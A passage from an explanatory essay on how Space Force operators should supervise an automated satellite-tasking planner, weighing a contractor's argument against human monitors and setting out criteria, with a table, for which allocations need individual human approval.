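Some in the industry doubt that keeping people involved, as all of these arrangements do, always helps. In Defense One's *As space becomes more crowded, Space Force turns to AI*, Pat Biltgen of Booz Allen Hamilton argues that distracted human monitors could reduce safety as automated systems become more effective and interconnected. Biltgen's "worst nightmare" is a multibillion-dollar network left on Christmas Eve to its lowest-ranking operator, who has a red button marked "Turn off the United States"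 and is tired, alone and overwhelmed with data.

Biltgen specializes in AI at Booz Allen Hamilton, a defense contractor that stands to gain if the military automates more. The scenario is also hypothetical. But the concern is consistent with the experiments on time pressure and workload.

Removing the operator would also remove knowledge that the machine lacks, such as the political news that MACHINA's users mentioned. In the four-drone experiment, only the operators could act on the messages canceling an attack. They sometimes failed to, but without them the drones would have attacked every canceled target they reached.

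Biltgen's example is a better argument against giving a tired person sweeping authority than against involving people at all. In the afternoon, a rested crew could enter priorities and limits based on the day's political and operational news. The operator on Christmas Eve would then need only the power to pause a particular sensor or call a more senior officer. Something unforeseen will still happen at night, so the operator must be able to reach someone who understands it.

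At the same event, Seth Whitworth, a Space Force official, asked how much trust it would take for one person to review 10, 20 or 1,000 objects, and said the service did not yet know the right number. That number probably depends on what "review" means. One person might set priorities for 1,000 objects or audit a sample of the observations, but could not examine every observation.

### Which allocations still need individual approval

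Individual approval is most useful for allocations that are rare, consequential, hard to reverse and slow enough for a person to examine. When allocations are rare, the crew has time for each one. The possible harm must be large enough to justify the delay and the wrongful refusal of some good plans. If a mistake is easy to reverse, a veto or a later correction is less burdensome than approving each allocation in advance. If there is no time to examine a proposal, approval adds little except delay.

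| Allocation | How it fits the criteria | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an inspection satellite close to a foreign spacecraft | Meets all four | Individual approval |
| Taking a satellite off another command's top-priority target for tomorrow's operation | Meets all four if such requests are rare | Individual approval by someone with authority over both commands |
| Pointing a telescope at a satellite that has just maneuvered | Consequential, but may allow only minutes | Automatic, with an alert and a veto |
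| Illuminating a foreign satellite with a laser at short notice | Consequential and hard to reverse, but too fast to examine | Permission or prohibition decided in advance |
| Another routine look at a rocket body | Common and low in consequence | Priorities and a sampled audit |

If an allocation could do great harm but has to happen within seconds, someone should decide in advance whether the planner may ever make it. Requiring approval at that moment would force the operator to either guess or miss the opportunity.

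If 20 allocations a day met all four criteria, operators could spend ten minutes on each and finish in less than three and a half hours. They would have time to call another unit about a doubtful forecast or ask whether a diplomatic visit was under way. If the number rose to 500, operators would soon have only seconds for each decision again, so the unit would need to tighten the criteria.

When operators approve only some allocations, they can forget which ones are waiting for them. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) reviews Air Force experiments in which people assigned imaging tasks to drones and then replanned the drones' routes. People completed both jobs faster when the two had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. A follow-up experiment with a heavier workload found further evidence of mode errors,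 in which people act on a false belief about what the automation is set to do.

A telescope operator could make the same kind of mistake by assuming that an urgent observation had gone ahead when it was still waiting for approval, or that a provocative one was waiting when it had already begun. A short list of allocations that need approval, kept the same from shift to shift, would make such mistakes less likely than a rule that changes with the planner's confidence or the crew's workload. The screen should also show what will happen to each proposal if nobody responds.
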